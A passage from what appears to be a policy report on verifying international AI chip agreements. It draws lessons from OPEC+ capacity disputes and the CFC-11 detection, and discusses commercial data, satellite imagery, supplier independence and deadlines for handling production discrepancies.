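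The members' latest dispute is about capacity. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) describes the rules for a review meant to set the 2027 quotas. A US consulting firm would assess most members, and a non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, which are under sanctions. For Iran, OPEC would use the secondary sources' three-month average. OPEC named the two firms in November 2026 as DeGolyer & MacNaughton and Shri Chandra, according to the Russian news agency Prime. It had earlier planned to use three external sources (S&P Global, 2025).

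Iraq rejected its assessed production capacity, which Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, put at 4.9 million barrels a day. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026) cites 5 million, against Iraq's claim of 5.2 million. The gap is only 4 to 6 percent, less than the error in most estimates of chip output. Even so, OPEC+ postponed its decision to June 2027 at the latest and allowed further talks until the end of March, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) reports that Iraq may suspend its membership. Angola had already left after an earlier dispute over its target.

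Oil producers want a high capacity figure because it brings a higher quota, whereas a state hiding chips would want a low one. Either can gain from delay, so an AI agreement should set a deadline for objections and specify which figure applies until the parties resolve them.

### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end nearly all production of CFC-11 by 2010, and governments reported almost none. The gas was once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so the scientists concluded that someone was probably making more.

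Global measurements could not show which country was responsible. In 2019 a second team, led by Matthew Rigby, combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models. The team attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers that admitted using the gas. China increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year from their recent level.

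The method worked because CFC-11 has no significant natural source, lasts for about 50 years and spreads through the whole atmosphere. Measurements from a few stations are therefore enough to estimate global emissions without government data. A finished AI chip gives off nothing that a distant station could detect. Chip factories do release fluorinated gases, but factories making phone chips or displays release many of the same gases, and treatment equipment destroys much of the gas before it reaches the air. For chips, the closest equivalent to a global measurement is the total amount of HBM sold, which outsiders can learn only from companies' records.

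### What an AI body could buy

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite imagery, to reveal the broad shape of a state's investments in computing and power. They see limited use for these methods in learning what computations a state runs. Factories are easier to monitor this way because they are large and buy from many suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests starting with techniques such as self-reporting while engineers develop checks built into chips. Commercial data would be one of the few ways to test those early reports.

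Companies can already buy some of this data to help them comply with sanctions and trade laws. In a 2026 sales brief, *Securing the $10 Trillion AI Supply Chain*, the American data company Sayari offers trade data and records of corporate ownership in more than 250 jurisdictions. A partner company collects lists of the components in each product. Sayari acknowledges that without such lists, a buyer may face millions of possible links between companies, many of them false.

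| Purchase | Question it could help answer | Possible suppliers | What the contract should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity models | Could the declared lines have made more? | SemiAnalysis, TrendForce | The working model and past forecasts |
| Shipment records | Who received the machines or memory? | ImportGenius, Sayari | The original records, with dates |
| Ownership data | Does an unknown buyer belong to a chipmaker? | Sayari | Copies of the registry filings |
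| Teardowns | Which foundry made this chip? | TechInsights, SemiAnalysis | All images and measurements, and the remains of the chip |
| Satellite images | Is there an undeclared factory? | Airbus, Planet, Vantor | The original image and the time it was taken |

Few suppliers publish what they charge large institutions, and Sayari's brief gives no price. Resellers do advertise single high-resolution satellite images for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. At an assumed $1,000 per image, buying weekly images of 100 sites from each of two satellite companies would cost $10.4 million a year.

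Governments spend far more. In 2022 the US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, awarded Maxar, now called Vantor, a contract worth up to $3.24 billion over ten years. That averages up to $324 million a year, about 31 times the cost of the weekly images. The AI body would be a minor customer of a company that depends heavily on one of the body's member states.

### What satellite images show about a factory

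A new chip factory is hard to hide. Construction usually takes years, and images can show when the foundations, cleanroom frame, gas and water plants, and electrical substation were built. Radar satellites can track the work at night or through clouds, and thermal images may show when the cooling system starts running. A state that denied having the factory or claimed it was unfinished would have trouble explaining these images.

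However, images don't show who controls a factory. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* published satellite images of three chip plants in Shenzhen. The images showed how quickly the plants were built, but the newspaper relied on people familiar with the projects to link the plants to Huawei. Ownership records might help, unless the state has closed its registry.

A factory's output is even harder to estimate from satellite images, because they don't show the machines inside, the process they run or the yield. Heat is also a poor guide to output, because a cleanroom's fans and air conditioning run around the clock even when the factory is processing few wafers. Heat is more useful for data centers, where most of the electricity goes into the chips, so the cooling equipment gives a fair idea of how many are running.

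Suppose images show a building with room for 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. If the factory runs at 70 to 100 percent of capacity, with a die yield of 40 to 70 percent and the 90 percent packaging yield used earlier, it could make between 151,000 and 567,000 chips the size of a B300 each month. The images might look the same if the factory made phone processors and no AI chips.

Packaging lines are easier to hide than wafer factories because they can go into existing buildings. In 2024 TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux to use for advanced packaging. Anyone searching images for new construction could easily have overlooked it.

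The body could measure these limits before relying on images. *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2025) lists visible signs of activity at each stage of a plant's life, from construction to decommissioning, and rates how detectable they are in three types of commercial imagery. A similar study of chip factories could start in Taiwan and Arizona, where companies have announced when their factories opened. Analysts would estimate opening dates and capacities from images alone, then compare their estimates with the companies' statements.

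### Choosing and controlling suppliers

An ordinary data license lets a customer read a report but not pass it on. If the body can't show its evidence to a state it accuses, the state can't point out mistakes, and other governments can't check the accusation. The body should therefore buy the right to show the relevant data to the accused state and to its own governing board, and to keep copies after the subscription ends. Suppliers will charge more for these rights. Some will refuse to sell them because they have promised their sources anonymity, and the body should use data from those suppliers only to decide which questions to ask.

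Undisclosed methods can also hide shared sources. OPEC can average eight numbers without knowing whether several came from the same tanker data. An AI body should ask each supplier for its working model and the type of source behind each input, such as an equipment maker or a company's accounts. A supplier worried about competitors could let the body's analysts examine the model at the supplier's premises. The body should also keep every past forecast, since it needs to know how large a supplier's errors usually are before deciding how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm.

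A supplier's home government may interfere. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had provided through a Maxar platform. A coalition led by the United States and China could face similar interference from either government. An American supplier might lose permission to deliver images of an American factory, and China already bans its citizens from cooperating with TechInsights. The body should buy important data from companies in at least two countries, preferably including one that isn't a major chip producer. It should also order images of many sites on a fixed schedule. If it suddenly ordered images of one building, the supplier, and perhaps a government, would learn what inspectors suspect.

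Using several suppliers helps only if they are separate, so the body has to check who owns them, as S&P Global's two places on OPEC's list show. It could give suppliers fixed, staggered terms of several years. Members should be able to remove a supplier early only for published reasons, such as repeated large errors, and a state under investigation should have no vote. Without these rules, governments could replace a critical analyst as easily as OPEC's ministers did.

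The body also needs its own analysts. A small team could repeat the main calculations from company accounts, notice when two data suppliers share a source, and keep working if a supplier's contract ended. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with powers and methods that states can expand later. Buying data and training analysts would be a fairly cheap way to start, because neither requires access to a factory.

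Confidential business data needs stricter handling. Iran has told the IAEA that it worries about the misuse of information on its nuclear program, particularly since the United States offered a reward of up to $20 million for such information. Chipmakers would also worry because their production figures can move share prices. If a company's output fell by a fifth, staff at the body who saw the figure could profit by selling the company's shares before its next earnings report. The body should forbid its staff to trade shares in chip companies, let them read the most sensitive records only at the company's offices, and publish ranges instead of exact figures.

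### Handling a discrepancy in chip output

An AI body could follow the same order as the IAEA but set a deadline for each step. The limits below are only illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check the estimate with a second supplier and look for errors in timing or classification | The body's analysts | 30 days |
| Answer a written question, with the evidence attached | The state | 30 days |
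| Open the relevant records, warehouse or building | The state | 7 days |
| Write a report that includes the state's full reply | The technical body | 30 days |
| Decide whether the state broke the agreement | The governing board | 30 days |

The whole process would take 127 days. A state hiding 500,000 H100-equivalents a year would make another 174,000 in that time, so the board might want the power to shorten the steps in urgent cases.

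The right of reply also makes findings more accurate, because the state knows things that outsiders can only estimate. If the state attributed surplus memory to packaging losses or unused stock, for example, inspectors could check the test records or the warehouse.

The board should also be able to leave a case open, since an honest state may have lost the records that would clear it. An estimate alone, even one that several data suppliers agree on, should justify only a question or a request for access. Before finding a violation, the board should require stronger evidence, such as a chip with an undeclared serial number, a supplier's delivery note that contradicts the declaration, or the state's refusal to let inspectors in.
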